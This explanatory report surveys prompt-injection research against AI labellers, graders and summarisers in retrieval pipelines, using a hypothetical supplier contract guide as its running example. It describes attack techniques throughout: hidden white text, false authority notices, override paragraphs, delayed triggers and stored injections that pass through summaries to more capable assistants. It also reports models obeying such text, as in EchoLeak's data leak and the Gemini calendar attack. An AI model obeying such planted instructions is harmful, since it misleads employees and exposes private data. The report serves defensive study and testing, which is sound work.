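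The false notice was usually the most effective method and the keywords the least. With GPT-4o mini, the notice raised 97.5% of labels, compared with 40% for the invented job, 12.6% for the direct instruction and 6.6% for the keywords. The notice misstates the standard for judging candidates without changing the candidate's own history. The equivalent in the supplier's guide would be a line claiming that the company now treats every current contract guide as fully reliable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false standard, because the notices were long and also included instructions to treat everyone as a strong match.

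The amount of reasoning a model did before answering sometimes greatly affected how often attacks raised its labels. Attacks raised about 95% of labels from GPT-5 Mini at its minimal reasoning setting and about 20% at its high setting.

An attack can't raise the rating of a candidate the model already considers a strong match, so these success rates also depend on how strictly each model rates candidates without an attack. In a larger comparison without attacks, one DeepSeek model rated 34% of candidates as strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 1.3% that way. If the DeepSeek model was equally lenient in the attack tests, attacks on it could have succeeded at most about two thirds of the time.

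An attack can change a label without making it wrong. Mu and colleagues asked three people with experience of technical hiring to label 61 pairs. All three agreed on only 20, and in 19 of those they judged the candidate unsuitable. Without an attack, the models rejected 94.7% of these 19. Under attack, they upgraded 42.2%, averaged over models and methods. The sample is small, but it is the part of the study where the changed labels were clearly wrong.

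A reliability score for a contract guide is probably no more objective than a judgement of how well a candidate fits a job. If honest reviewers would disagree over whether the guide deserves a 2 or a 3, an auditor who finds a 3 has little reason to suspect interference.

### Newer models grading papers

Both résumé studies used models from 2025 or earlier. In April 2026, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School published *This is an Excellent Paper*, a larger test on more capable models. They ran roughly 40,000 grading trials with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o mini.

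The models graded 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on five criteria, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The grading prompt steered scores towards the middle of the scale, which left room for an injection to raise them. The researchers inserted instructions to give full marks, written either as one sentence or as a long paragraph that claimed authority over all earlier instructions. They placed these at the beginning, middle or end of a paper, and repeated every combination ten times.

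Averaged over the three newer model families, injections raised grades by 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. Grades from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 barely changed, but Gemini 3 Pro's grades for the research papers rose by more than ten percentage points when the injection was at the beginning or middle. Injections at the end had no effect on those grades. GPT-4o mini's grades rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and the long paragraph affected them up to six times as much as the single sentence.

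This result is encouraging for anyone who uses a leading model, and vendors have released newer models since. But it measures average inflation, so it can't be compared directly with the success rates in the two résumé studies, and it could hide large increases for a few papers. The strings were also simple, and Wanjura and colleagues warn that more varied attacks could work better.

Some apparent rules from 2025 now look weaker. GPT-5.2 resisted attacks almost as well with its reasoning switched off as with it on, although the GPT-5 Mini results had suggested that reasoning protects a model. Model size doesn't reliably predict resistance either, since Indeed's attacks worked slightly more often on gpt-4.1-mini than on the smaller gpt-4.1-nano. The most dangerous part of a document also varies between models. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable to text at the end in both the grading study and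 the work by Mu and colleagues, whereas Gemini 3 Pro ignored text at the end of a paper.

The newer models almost never mentioned the injections they resisted, pointing one out in 1.4% of trials (0.1% for Claude Opus 4.5). An operator who stores only the grade would not learn of the attempt. Indeed uses an extra field to request this information explicitly, which seems wiser than relying on a model to include it unprompted.

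### Praise that contains no instruction

Some text that raises a score is much harder to classify as an attack. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They added one of two sentences to a résumé. One called the candidate exceptionally well qualified, and the other ordered the model to rate the candidate above everyone else, whatever the résumé said. Neither sentence added new skills or years of experience.

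When all ten candidates were equally experienced and one résumé carried the extra text, the results were:

| Model | Added text | Rounds in which the candidate rose | Average places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 86.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 85.4% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 7.4% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 59.7% | 2.4 |

Praise alone influenced DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings as much as a command did, but it had less effect when the candidates really differed. In a pool where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, praise moved a five-year candidate up three places on average, while a command moved one up six and a half.

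The order is a prompt injection by any definition, because a model that obeys it follows the applicant instead of the employer. The praise contains no command. Cover letters are full of such sentences, and one might sway a human recruiter. The researchers had instructed the model to judge each résumé by its text, which included the praise, so DeepSeek-V3.2 arguably did the task the employer wanted, but did it badly.

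Baxi and colleagues call both sentences prompt injection, which they define as self-promotional text that adds no qualifications but aims to influence the model. That definition depends on the author's purpose, but a sentence looks the same whether the author wrote it for a recruiter or a model. Akdemir and Levy instead think an applicant goes too far by hiding instructions from human reviewers or by trying to impose their own preferences on the matching system, a standard that would allow visible praise.

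The careful clerk from the first section provides a more useful test here than either definition. The clerk would give no credit for an unsupported boast, so a label that rises because of one is distorted, whether or not the boast was meant as an attack. Unintended influences can also distort labels. According to the University of Maryland (2026), a working paper by one of its doctoral students and two colleagues reports that screening models may favour résumés written by the same model. An applicant could benefit from this without knowing it, and there would be no particular sentence to remove.

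Suppliers routinely praise themselves. A guide that calls itself the definitive and independently vetted reference may be ordinary marketing, and a pipeline that rejected such language would reject most brochures. But if the annotator's model reacts to praise as DeepSeek-V3.2 did, this language will raise the guide's reliability score even if nobody intended it to.

In the ranking experiments, the advantage shrank as more candidates used the same trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it approached zero once about 80% of them did. This happens because only one candidate can rank first. Documents scored separately don't compete in this way, so if twenty suppliers all praise their own guides, all twenty can get a 4.

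### How often applicants hide text

In all these experiments, researchers inserted the text themselves. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what applicants do on their own, using 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Of these, 83,277 came from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025, and 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

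Their main detector first uses simple rules to find text that a person would struggle to see because it is smaller than four points, very close in colour to the background, or in a region where the rendered page shows almost no ink. These rules flag about 2% of résumés. A language model then reads only the flagged excerpts and judges whether each is an attempt at manipulation or an accident, such as a leftover watermark.

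A second detector uses a vision-language model to compare the page images with the extracted text and identify anything that appears only in the extracted text. It costs over a cent and takes about 25 seconds per résumé, compared with a hundredth of a cent and 1.35 seconds for the first detector.

The researchers ran both on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand:

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked | Confirmed |
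|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules and language model only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Vision model only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

They estimated from these checks that 86% of the first detector's flags were correct, and 93% of the second's. They used the cheaper detector for the full count, and it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rates in the two collections were similar (1.19% and 0.91%).

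Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, which seems too confident. If 14% of the flags are false alarms, the confirmed share falls to about 0.9%. Missed cases would raise it by an unknown amount. They found no missed cases in a sample of 100, but that is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, three times the prevalence they report. A fair estimate is around 1%, and possibly a good deal more.

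The trend is less dramatic than some summaries suggest. In the longer collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other collection, it fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), Duke University's account of the study, reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, but this appears to refer to the estimated number of such résumés, which kept growing because hireEZ received more résumés overall.

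The 1% figure covers all hidden text in résumés, and only part of that text is aimed at language models. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, only hidden lists of skills, descriptions of experience, or requirements copied from the job posting. The shares given for the two collections imply that about 140 résumés contained an instruction, or roughly one in 1,400. Hidden skill lists also appear in résumés from 2019, before screening with language models was common, so those applicants were presumably targeting ordinary keyword search.

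It also doesn't measure dishonesty, because the researchers didn't check whether the hidden claims were true. An applicant may know every tool on an invisible list. Kingery adds that some people may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text.

This mixture explains why detectors that read only text performed so badly. A list of programming languages is normal in a résumé, and only its invisibility marks it as hostile. On a test set of 10,000 résumés with 100 hostile ones, PromptGuard found five of the hostile résumés. PromptArmor, which asks a language model whether the input contains an injection, found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but so few of the résumés it flagged were hostile that it must have flagged nearly every résumé in the set. Both new detectors had flagged all 100 hostile résumés, so the test can't show what those two detectors miss.

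Zhang and colleagues chose not to test whether any of the hidden text changed a hiring decision. Experiments by Mu and colleagues offer a hint, since keyword lists were usually the weakest of the four attacks they tried. More specific hidden claims may work better. The encouraging Wharton results apply least to these claims, because resisting an order to award full marks is a different skill from doubting a plausible line about a certificate. The newer models in Li's controlled test accepted every such claim that the extractor passed on.

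### Papers under review and a court petition

Zhang and colleagues and Wanjura and colleagues both report that researchers have hidden instructions in manuscripts to obtain favourable peer reviews, and the first paper dates an incident to 2025. Both papers describe individual cases and don't measure how common the practice is. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for white text in a petition. The text instructed the court's AI systems to review the petition without challenging it. So even professionals who put their names to a document and could expect sanctions if someone noticed have tried this.

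### What hiring and grading can say about a company library

The mechanism carries over from Indeed's labeller to the supplier library's annotator, because both read text that an interested party wrote and return a value from a short list. If a forced format doesn't protect the labeller, there is no reason to expect it to protect the annotator. The wide gap between prompts for the same model should carry over too, so a team can't infer its exposure from which model it uses.

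These success rates don't transfer to contract guides. A résumé is supposed to argue for its author, and a labeller has to decide how much to believe. A contract guide is mostly terms and procedures, so a sentence about its own reliability might stand out more, or might pass as a formal statement. Contract guides are also long, and the one serious weakness among the newer models in the Wharton study appeared with longer papers. Because an annotator runs on every document, a company has a reason to choose a small, cheap model. Small models did worst in the Wharton and Indeed studies, so the leading models' resistance may not apply to the model the company uses.

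Some evidence suggests that laboratory figures understate how vulnerable real applications are. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) sent 143,745 queries to a range of systems, including 37 real applications, and reports that the real applications were more vulnerable than research set-ups. However, it covers much more than labelling, so its results can't be used to calculate a correction for laboratory figures on labelling.

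The prevalence figure applies even less well to a company library. Job seekers are numerous, often desperate, and can follow online tutorials, whereas most documents in a company library come from employees with nothing to gain from a false label. A supplier may have far more money at stake than a job applicant, but is also easy to identify and could lose a contract. Any of these differences could put the rate well above or below 1%.

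The experiments also test only attempts to raise a merit score. A supplier might instead want a lower sensitivity level, so that more people can open the guide, or a topic label that sends it to a friendlier team. Topics aren't ranked, so experiments on résumé scores don't show how easily a document can change its own topic label.

Developers can measure their own applications' exposure by running a similar analysis, as Akdemir and Levy recommend. For the supplier library, the company would take a few hundred real documents, add a test sentence to a copy of each, and run both versions through the extractor, prompt and model it actually uses. It should also run the unaltered documents twice, because Indeed's labels varied somewhat between identical runs, even with the models' randomness set to its minimum. Without the second run, the company would count ordinary variation as successful attacks.

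## How corrupted summaries are stored and read by other models

A summary can be wrong in far more ways than a score. An annotator that scores the supplier's guide must choose one of five values, so it can be wrong in at most four ways, and the guide's text can pass at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information through the score. If the annotator wrote a 60-word summary from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, the limit would be 60 × log₂ 1,000, or nearly 600 bits. Most of those word sequences would be nonsense, so the usable capacity is smaller, but it is easily enough for a false claim, a web address or an order to another model.

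Software can reject a score of 7 if 7 isn't an allowed value, but nobody can list every acceptable summary. Limiting the length or banning links would help a little, but most of the attacks below need only one sentence.

A filter only compares the annotation's score with a threshold. Employees and answering models read the summary as language, and an answering model may act on it.

### A summary that omits the liability clause

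Suppose page 31 of the guide caps the supplier's liability at one month's fees, far less than most customers would expect. The supplier would prefer that nobody noticed the clause, but can't delete it because it may need it in a dispute. It could add an instruction telling the annotator to describe only the benefits. It could also get much of the same effect without an instruction, by opening the guide with a page of "key terms" that omits the cap, since a page that already summarizes the guide is a reasonable source for an annotator that has to condense it.

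Either way, the database might store a sentence such as "Explains terms of sale, renewal and support, with standard liability provisions." Only the word "standard" is wrong, and an annotator could easily have left it out. Without that word, a reviewer who checked the summary against the guide, sentence by sentence, would find support for everything in it. The summary's fault would be that it omits the unusual cap, but a 60-word summary of a 12,000-word guide has to omit nearly everything. The careful clerk would probably have mentioned the cap, but a second clerk might not have.

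The clause is still in the knowledge base, in its own chunk, so an employee who asks about the liability cap will probably retrieve it and get the right answer. The omission mostly hurts people who don't know to ask about it. Someone who skims the list of results sees only the summary. If someone asks whether the guide contains anything unusual, no single chunk closely matches the question, so the answering model may have little besides the summary to work from.

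Slanted and invented content is easier to check, because the summary contains a sentence to compare with the source. But the comparison has to use the page as a person sees it. Automatic checks for invented claims usually use the extracted text instead, and if that text contains a hidden claim of certification, the same claim in the summary will pass.

### One hostile sentence in seven services

In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (August 2025), Lian, Wang and colleagues tested whether a sentence in an uploaded file could control the file's summary. They put a single plain-text instruction, with no formatting tricks, in the middle of an otherwise ordinary Word document. They then uploaded the document through each service's normal web page and made a routine request such as "Summarize this document".

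The researchers wrote four instructions. The suppression instruction was for the model to reply that it couldn't process the file because of a format problem. The substitution instruction was to write an unrelated sentence about the weather. The redirection instruction was to recommend a website instead of summarising. The framing instruction was to call the document outdated and mostly useless, however well written it was, and to include a set phrase.

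| Service | Suppression | Substitution | Redirection | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Followed | Followed | Followed | Followed |
| DeepSeek R1 | Followed | Followed | Followed | Followed |
| Kimi | Followed | Followed | Followed | Followed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blocked | Blocked | Followed | Followed |
| Perplexity | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Followed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
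| ChatGPT 4o | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The attacks worked in 15 of the 28 combinations. Framing worked on five services, more than any other instruction. One possible reason is that a model can slant a summary without plainly abandoning its task, as it would by replying with a remark about the weather. A summariser might legitimately call a document outdated, for example. Slanted summaries are also the result that employees are least likely to notice, which makes them worrying for the supplier.

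Each cell records only whether the attack worked, and the paper doesn't say how many attempts were made. Kimi's replies varied between identical tests, so some cells might change on a second run. The results show that these attacks were possible in 2025, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeeded.

Lian and colleagues blame the failures on services joining the user's request and the file's text in a prompt without a firm boundary. That explains why the attack can work, but not why three services followed every instruction and two followed none. The researchers had access only to the public web pages, so they couldn't inspect how any service built its prompt. Claude and ChatGPT may join text in much the same way and resist the attack because of training or a filter.

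Suppression seems to make sense for a document that a supplier has to upload but doesn't want people to read, such as a report of a security breach. If the stored summary is an error message about the file format, the supplier has met its obligation and few employees will open the file. Suppression seems pointless for a guide that the supplier wants customers to read.

### Peer reviews written by newer products

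A larger test from July 2026 used academic peer review, which is closer to summarising than scoring because the output is prose. Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin hid instructions in 100 real papers and collected 42,000 outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Search Engine Journal, instructions to write a favourable review, refuse the task, or send the reader to an outside address each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both products.

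These results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. ChatGPT 4o ignored Lian's versions of the refusal and redirection attacks, and instructions to award full marks barely changed GPT-5.2's grades in the Wharton experiments. Search Engine Journal names the products but not the model versions, so the Turin researchers may have tested weaker models. Differences in wording may explain more of the gap. Lian and colleagues used one deliberately simple sentence per attack, while the Turin team used five families of instruction in three positions in each paper. A service that ignores one crude sentence may still follow a better one, so a clean result on a single test string gives a company little assurance.

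Prose may be easier to corrupt than a grade, but comparing the Wharton team's study of grades with the Turin team's study of reviews can't establish this, because the studies differ in too many other ways.

Conference organisers could plant some of the Turin instructions to catch reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot. One was to mark the review with Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones, and it worked 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini. In a knowledge base, a document's author can therefore sometimes choose individual characters in a model's output without a human reader noticing.

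### Emails written for the summariser

Outside the laboratory, attackers have begun to write phishing emails for AI summarisers as well as people. The email security company Barracuda described such emails on 7 October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. The email also contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent.

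In another example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to add a false priority action to change a vendor's payment details. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, points out that the attacker wants the request to appear as the assistant's own recommendation. An employee who would distrust an unexpected email about bank details may well trust the assistant's to-do list. An attacker could exploit the same trust through the supplier's guide.

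Barracuda gave no figure for the size of the campaign, and neither account reports that anyone paid because of it. Barracuda also has a commercial interest in the threat. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) promotes its email protection as a defence against prompt injection and RAG poisoning. Darktrace, another security vendor, was more restrained in May 2026. Its *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) describes prompt injection as an emerging threat with only a handful of confirmed victims so far.

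These emails are similar to the documents an annotator reads, but an assistant that summarises an inbox usually writes for one person who can open the original message. An annotator writes a record for a whole company, and weeks may pass before anyone reads it.

### Hidden text in a Connecticut court filing

In the best-documented recent attempt, a man representing himself in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* in the Connecticut Superior Court filed documents in July 2026 with hidden white text in three-point type. The text contained an instruction for any AI model reviewing the filing to agree with it, and a request to reverse an earlier denial by the court's chief clerk. The law firm Alston & Bird reproduces the wording.

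The court found the hidden text without a detector. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* quotes the court's explanation that two filings seemed to have more white space than the plaintiff's others. The court warned him about concealed text and called a hearing, but he kept hiding messages, including one on the morning of the hearing. He told the judge that the first instructions were an audit of the court's AI systems and the later ones were a joke. The judge didn't find this credible and made him file on paper instead of electronically.

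The plaintiff's attempt at prompt injection had no effect on the case. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the judge's statement that the court doesn't use AI to review filings. The case is therefore evidence of why and how a litigant might try prompt injection, but not of how well it works.

The judge also considered that opposing lawyers could run such a file through their own software, and warned that any incoming document, from a witness statement to an expert report, could corrupt the output. This is similar to the supplier library, because a law firm that has a model summarise thousands of documents from the other side is annotating files written by people who want the firm to lose.

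The decision also identifies a gap in the court's own rules. They require people who use AI to verify its output, mainly to catch invented cases, but don't address someone corrupting the input. A company that checks its summaries only for invented facts has a similar gap, because the injected sentence really is in the file.

404 Media uploaded one of the motions to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against the plaintiff. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained an injection, it said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was one informal test, and a model's later account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of how it reasoned. According to the article, ChatGPT mentioned the injection only when asked, and a model annotating documents won't be asked unless the developer includes the question in the prompt.

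### How an instruction reaches a model with more permissions

In all these cases, the author wants to change what the summariser writes for its immediate reader. A stored prompt injection is aimed at another model that reads the stored text later. Suppose the supplier's guide contains a paragraph addressed to any assistant that answers questions about the contract. The paragraph tells the assistant to send renewal questions to the supplier's sales desk, through a link that includes the employee's contract details.

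The annotator reads the paragraph first. Its job is to describe what the guide covers, and a paragraph about renewal questions looks like part of the subject. It might copy the sentence or rewrite it as "Renewal questions go to the supplier's sales desk, using the link provided." The rewritten version looks like office procedure instead of a command to a model, so a detector that searches summaries for commands might miss it. Even a model that resists every order in a document can pass one on by summarising the document too faithfully.

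Next, the database saves the sentence in the summary field, where it no longer looks like the supplier's own claim. A developer may have told the answering model to distrust document text but left out metadata, because metadata seemed to come from inside the system.

Finally, an employee asks about renewals, and the answering model receives the record. The annotator could probably only return text, but the answering model acts on the employee's behalf and may be able to search their files or send messages. An attacker would target the annotator because an instruction that the annotator can't carry out can still do damage once a more powerful model reads it.

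Researchers at two companies have described the last two steps. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes a hypothetical database of people's favourite books, which users fill in through a web form. One user enters a question that other users might ask, followed by an instruction to disregard the other evidence and name *The Divine Comedy*. Because the question resembles real queries, the retriever finds the entry, and the instruction then changes the answer. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because the form is meant to collect text from users.

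*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, by Park for the security company Trend Micro, demonstrates a more harmful attack. Park built an assistant called Pandora and connected it to a sample sales database. In his scenario, a customer-service worker asks for a customer's purchase record, and one of its fields, such as the delivery instructions, contains a command that the customer wrote. The model should summarise the record, but instead it sends other employees a message that looks like an internal security notice and contains a disguised link.

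Park gives no success rate, and the attack works only if the summariser can send email. In both examples, the attacker's original words are also stored. In the supplier's library, the attacker's text passes through an annotator before it reaches the database, and the annotator may drop or alter the instruction.

### EchoLeak and the calendar attack used raw text

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows how a more powerful model can leak private data after reading planted text. An outsider sent an employee an email that contained instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email alongside the company's internal data. It could then put some of that data into a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically, without a click, which sent the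 data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, and said it knew of no affected customers.

Copilot read the email itself rather than an annotator's summary of it. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that retrieved text can make an assistant misuse its access, but it does not show whether the same instruction would have survived in a summary. An email also keeps its sender's name, and someone who finds a hostile one can delete it, whereas deleting the supplier's guide may not delete the summary made from it.

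In August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated a related attack on Google's Gemini, using instructions hidden in calendar invitations. As Search Engine Journal describes it, Gemini read the instructions when a user asked for a summary of the day's schedule, but they told it to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks". Gemini then opened the windows and turned on the boiler in a real apartment. Google added protections before the researchers published.

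The calendar, like the inbox, held the original text. But the delay would also be useful in an attack through an annotator. If a sentence applies only when an employee asks about renewals, the annotator has nothing to act on during ingestion, so a test for strange behaviour at that stage would find none.

### Whether an instruction survives summarising

For a single question, the chance that a stored instruction works through the summary is roughly

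P(success) = P(carried) × P(retrieved | carried) × P(obeyed | retrieved),

where "carried" means that the instruction's effect is still present in the stored summary. The studies above measure parts of this product. Lian's redirection attack shows that four of seven services would put an address of the attacker's choosing into their output. The Turin experiments found the same thing far more consistently. At the other end, the plain instructions that Zou and colleagues planted usually worked when the retriever found them, although with models that are now old.

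Multiplying such figures would be a mistake. In the first two studies, the model that wrote the output only had to follow an instruction addressed to it. A stored injection is addressed to another model, so the annotator has to preserve it, which is a different task from following it. The passages in Zou's tests were also intact, whereas a summary may keep only a paraphrase. Lian and colleagues didn't give the first model's reply to a second model.

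The amount of compression probably matters a great deal. If a model reduces a 12,000-word guide to 60 words, it keeps one word in 200, and a stray paragraph has to seem important to leave any trace. A pipeline that summarises each 300-word chunk in 40 words keeps more than one word in eight, and the same paragraph makes up a large part of its chunk. The supplier can also repeat the paragraph in every chapter.

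Some pipelines show the annotator its own summary of the previous chunk, so an instruction copied from a document into one summary becomes input for the next. Systems that merge summaries across documents can spread it further.

A low success rate is also more worrying for a stored record than for a single chat, because employees may retrieve the record all year. Suppose the answering model followed the stored sentence in only 2% of readings, and each reading were independent. After 200 readings, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Real readings aren't independent, because the same model receives the same sentence each time and may never follow it, so the actual chance may be lower.

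A company could test its own pipeline without any harmful text. It would copy a real document and add a sentence asking any later assistant to end its answers with a particular nonsense word. After ingestion, it would search the summary for the word or a paraphrase of the request, and then ask the answering model ordinary questions. It should ask them once with the whole record and once with the original chunk removed, because the chunk alone could make the word appear in an answer, even without an annotator.

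A summary that reports the request, for example by noting that the document contains text addressed to AI systems, is harder to classify. It may warn a human reader but still give the answering model enough information to act on the request. The second half of the test would show whether the model does so.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons that write to memory

The closest real-world parallel to a corrupted stored summary comes from marketing. Many AI assistants save facts and preferences to a memory that they use in later conversations. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

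Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in fields including health, finance and legal services. One, a security vendor, asked the assistant to read a PDF and remember the vendor as an authoritative source on the subject. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to save. Anyone can copy the method, because a free software package supplies the code for the buttons.

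Microsoft counted attempts, but its report gives no figure for how many prompts changed a memory or how many memories changed a recommendation. Microsoft found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that researchers could no longer reproduce some behaviours people had reported in its own Copilot.

The buttons also avoid the hardest part of attacking an annotator, which is getting the model to follow instructions inside a document. When a visitor clicks a button, the assistant receives the prompt as the visitor's own message, and it is supposed to follow its user. A well-trained model has some reason to ignore the supplier's paragraph, because that text is part of a document. Microsoft lists documents and emails as another route into an assistant's memory, but all the cases it counted used links.

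The report is more useful as evidence about motive. Every case that Microsoft found involved a real business, and the prompts named the company they promoted, which suggests that a known supplier might try the same thing even with a contract to lose. These companies may have regarded the buttons as ordinary search marketing, and some might be unwilling to hide instructions in a contract document. But the prompts asked for the company to be treated as a trusted source, which is very close to what a supplier would want from its own summary or reliability score.

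Once such a request is saved, the assistant treats it as the user's preference, much as a library presents a model's summary as the company's own description. Copilot users can at least view their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. A false memory affects one person's assistant, while every employee whose search returns the guide sees the supplier's summary.

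## How annotations change what is retrieved

A corrupted summary does no harm until a search returns the record that contains it, but annotations also affect which records a search returns. Annotation text indexed with a chunk changes how closely the record matches a question. Filters and ranking rules based on labels, dates and scores can move a record much further in the rankings or remove it from the results.

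### Adding context to each chunk

A chunk cut from a long document often lacks the details that people search for. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a sentence in a financial filing that reports 3% revenue growth since the previous quarter. The sentence names neither the company nor the quarter, so a search for either could miss it.

In the method Anthropic published in 2024, a model receives the whole document and one chunk, then writes a passage, usually 50 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), explaining where the chunk fits in the document. Software puts the passage in front of the chunk and embeds the two together. The combined text also goes into a BM25 index, which ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

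Anthropic tested the method on code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured how many relevant documents were missing from the top 20 results:

| Set-up | Relevant documents missing |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of plain chunks | 5.7% |
| Embeddings of chunks with added context | 3.7% |
| The same, plus BM25 with added context | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

A reranker is a second model that scores each result against the question and reorders the list. In these tests it received the first 150 results and kept the best 20.

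Anthropic assumes 800-token chunks in its cost estimate. At that size, the added context is at most about a tenth of the indexed text, but including it in the embeddings removed about a third of retrieval failures. Anthropic doesn't report any tests with hostile documents, but the results show that a little model-written text can strongly affect retrieval.

The method also lets one paragraph influence the context written for every chunk, because the model reads the full document each time. A 12,000-word guide is roughly 16,000 tokens, or 20 chunks of that size, so the model would read each paragraph 20 times, once per chunk. Suppose a paragraph near the front of the supplier's guide falsely states that the buyer's legal department has approved every section as standard terms. The model is asked to explain each chunk in light of the whole document, so it could reasonably describe the chunk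 on liability as "approved standard liability terms", and it might do the same for renewals and payment.

All these chunks would rank higher when an employee asks about approved terms, even if no search returned the false paragraph itself. A reviewer who read the original liability chunk would find nothing wrong with it. How often this would happen is unknown, and a model limited to 100 tokens might just name the section and leave out the approval.

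### How far an annotation can move a record

Retrievers often compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers treated as vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For unit vectors, which have length 1, it equals the dot product u · v.

Suppose that an employee's question *q* has a similarity of 0.30 to a chunk *c* and 0.80 to its annotation *a*, and that the chunk and the annotation have a similarity of 0.20 to each other. If the system averages the unit vectors for the chunk and the annotation, the record's similarity to the question becomes

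cos(q, c + a) = (0.30 + 0.80) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.20) = 1.10 / 1.549 ≈ 0.71.

The annotation has more than doubled the record's similarity to the question. The new similarity is higher than 0.55, the midpoint of the two similarities, because the average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either of them, and cosine similarity divides by length.

The same arithmetic can make a record harder to find. If the chunk's similarity to the question is 0.80 and the annotation's is only 0.10, the average has a similarity of 0.58. A false error message stored as the summary, like those some services wrote for Lian and colleagues, could therefore have this effect on every chunk that carries it.

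When software puts an annotation in front of a chunk, a real embedding model processes them together, and the words of one can change how the model represents the other. The similarity could therefore be above or below the 0.71 that simple averaging gives.

Some systems do average vectors, however. In *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yousuf, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an index that combines a chunk's unit vector with one for its metadata, and weighted the two equally in their main results. *A Systematic Framework for Enterprise Knowledge Retrieval* instead gave the content 90% of the weight and the metadata 10%, because more metadata diluted the content. It represented the metadata by word frequencies, so its vectors differ from those in the example. With a 90:10 split, the example's similarity would rise only from 0.30 to 0.38. A developer who tunes this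 weight to improve search results therefore also changes how much a bad annotation can affect retrieval.

Yousuf and colleagues used 25 annual reports from five American technology companies, which repeat much of their wording from year to year. The metadata was accurate and included the company, year and section. On the more detailed questions, with one OpenAI embedding model, a supporting passage appeared in the top five results 32% of the time without metadata, 60% with averaging, and 65% when the metadata was put in front of each chunk as text.

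Shared metadata also pulled a report's chunks closer together. Among pairs of chunks from the same company and year, the share with a similarity of at least 0.8 rose from 0.7% to about 41% with averaging. A false document-level annotation copied to every chunk of the supplier's guide could therefore move the whole guide towards the same questions. Removing the company and year hurt retrieval more than removing section titles, so a false company name or date would probably do more damage than a false heading.

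### Generated questions and keywords

Some annotators write questions that a chunk could answer, and software indexes these with the chunk. Employees usually search by asking questions, so a stored question may match theirs more closely than the chunk's own text does.

In *PoisonedRAG*, the attacker had to guess a question and plant a text written to match it. An annotator that generates questions does some of this work for the supplier. The guide could include a page of frequently asked questions, some much broader than the guide's contents, such as "What notice period applies to software contracts?" The annotator might reasonably copy that question into the record. The guide would then match questions about contracts with other suppliers, even though it contains no instruction to a model.

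Keywords matter most in a BM25 index, because BM25 can match exact terms that an embedding may miss. If the guide compares the supplier's product with a rival's, the annotator might list the rival's product as a keyword, and the guide would then appear in searches for that product. A rare name would help the supplier more than a common word such as "contract". Repeating the name would help less each time, because BM25 limits how much each further occurrence adds to the score.

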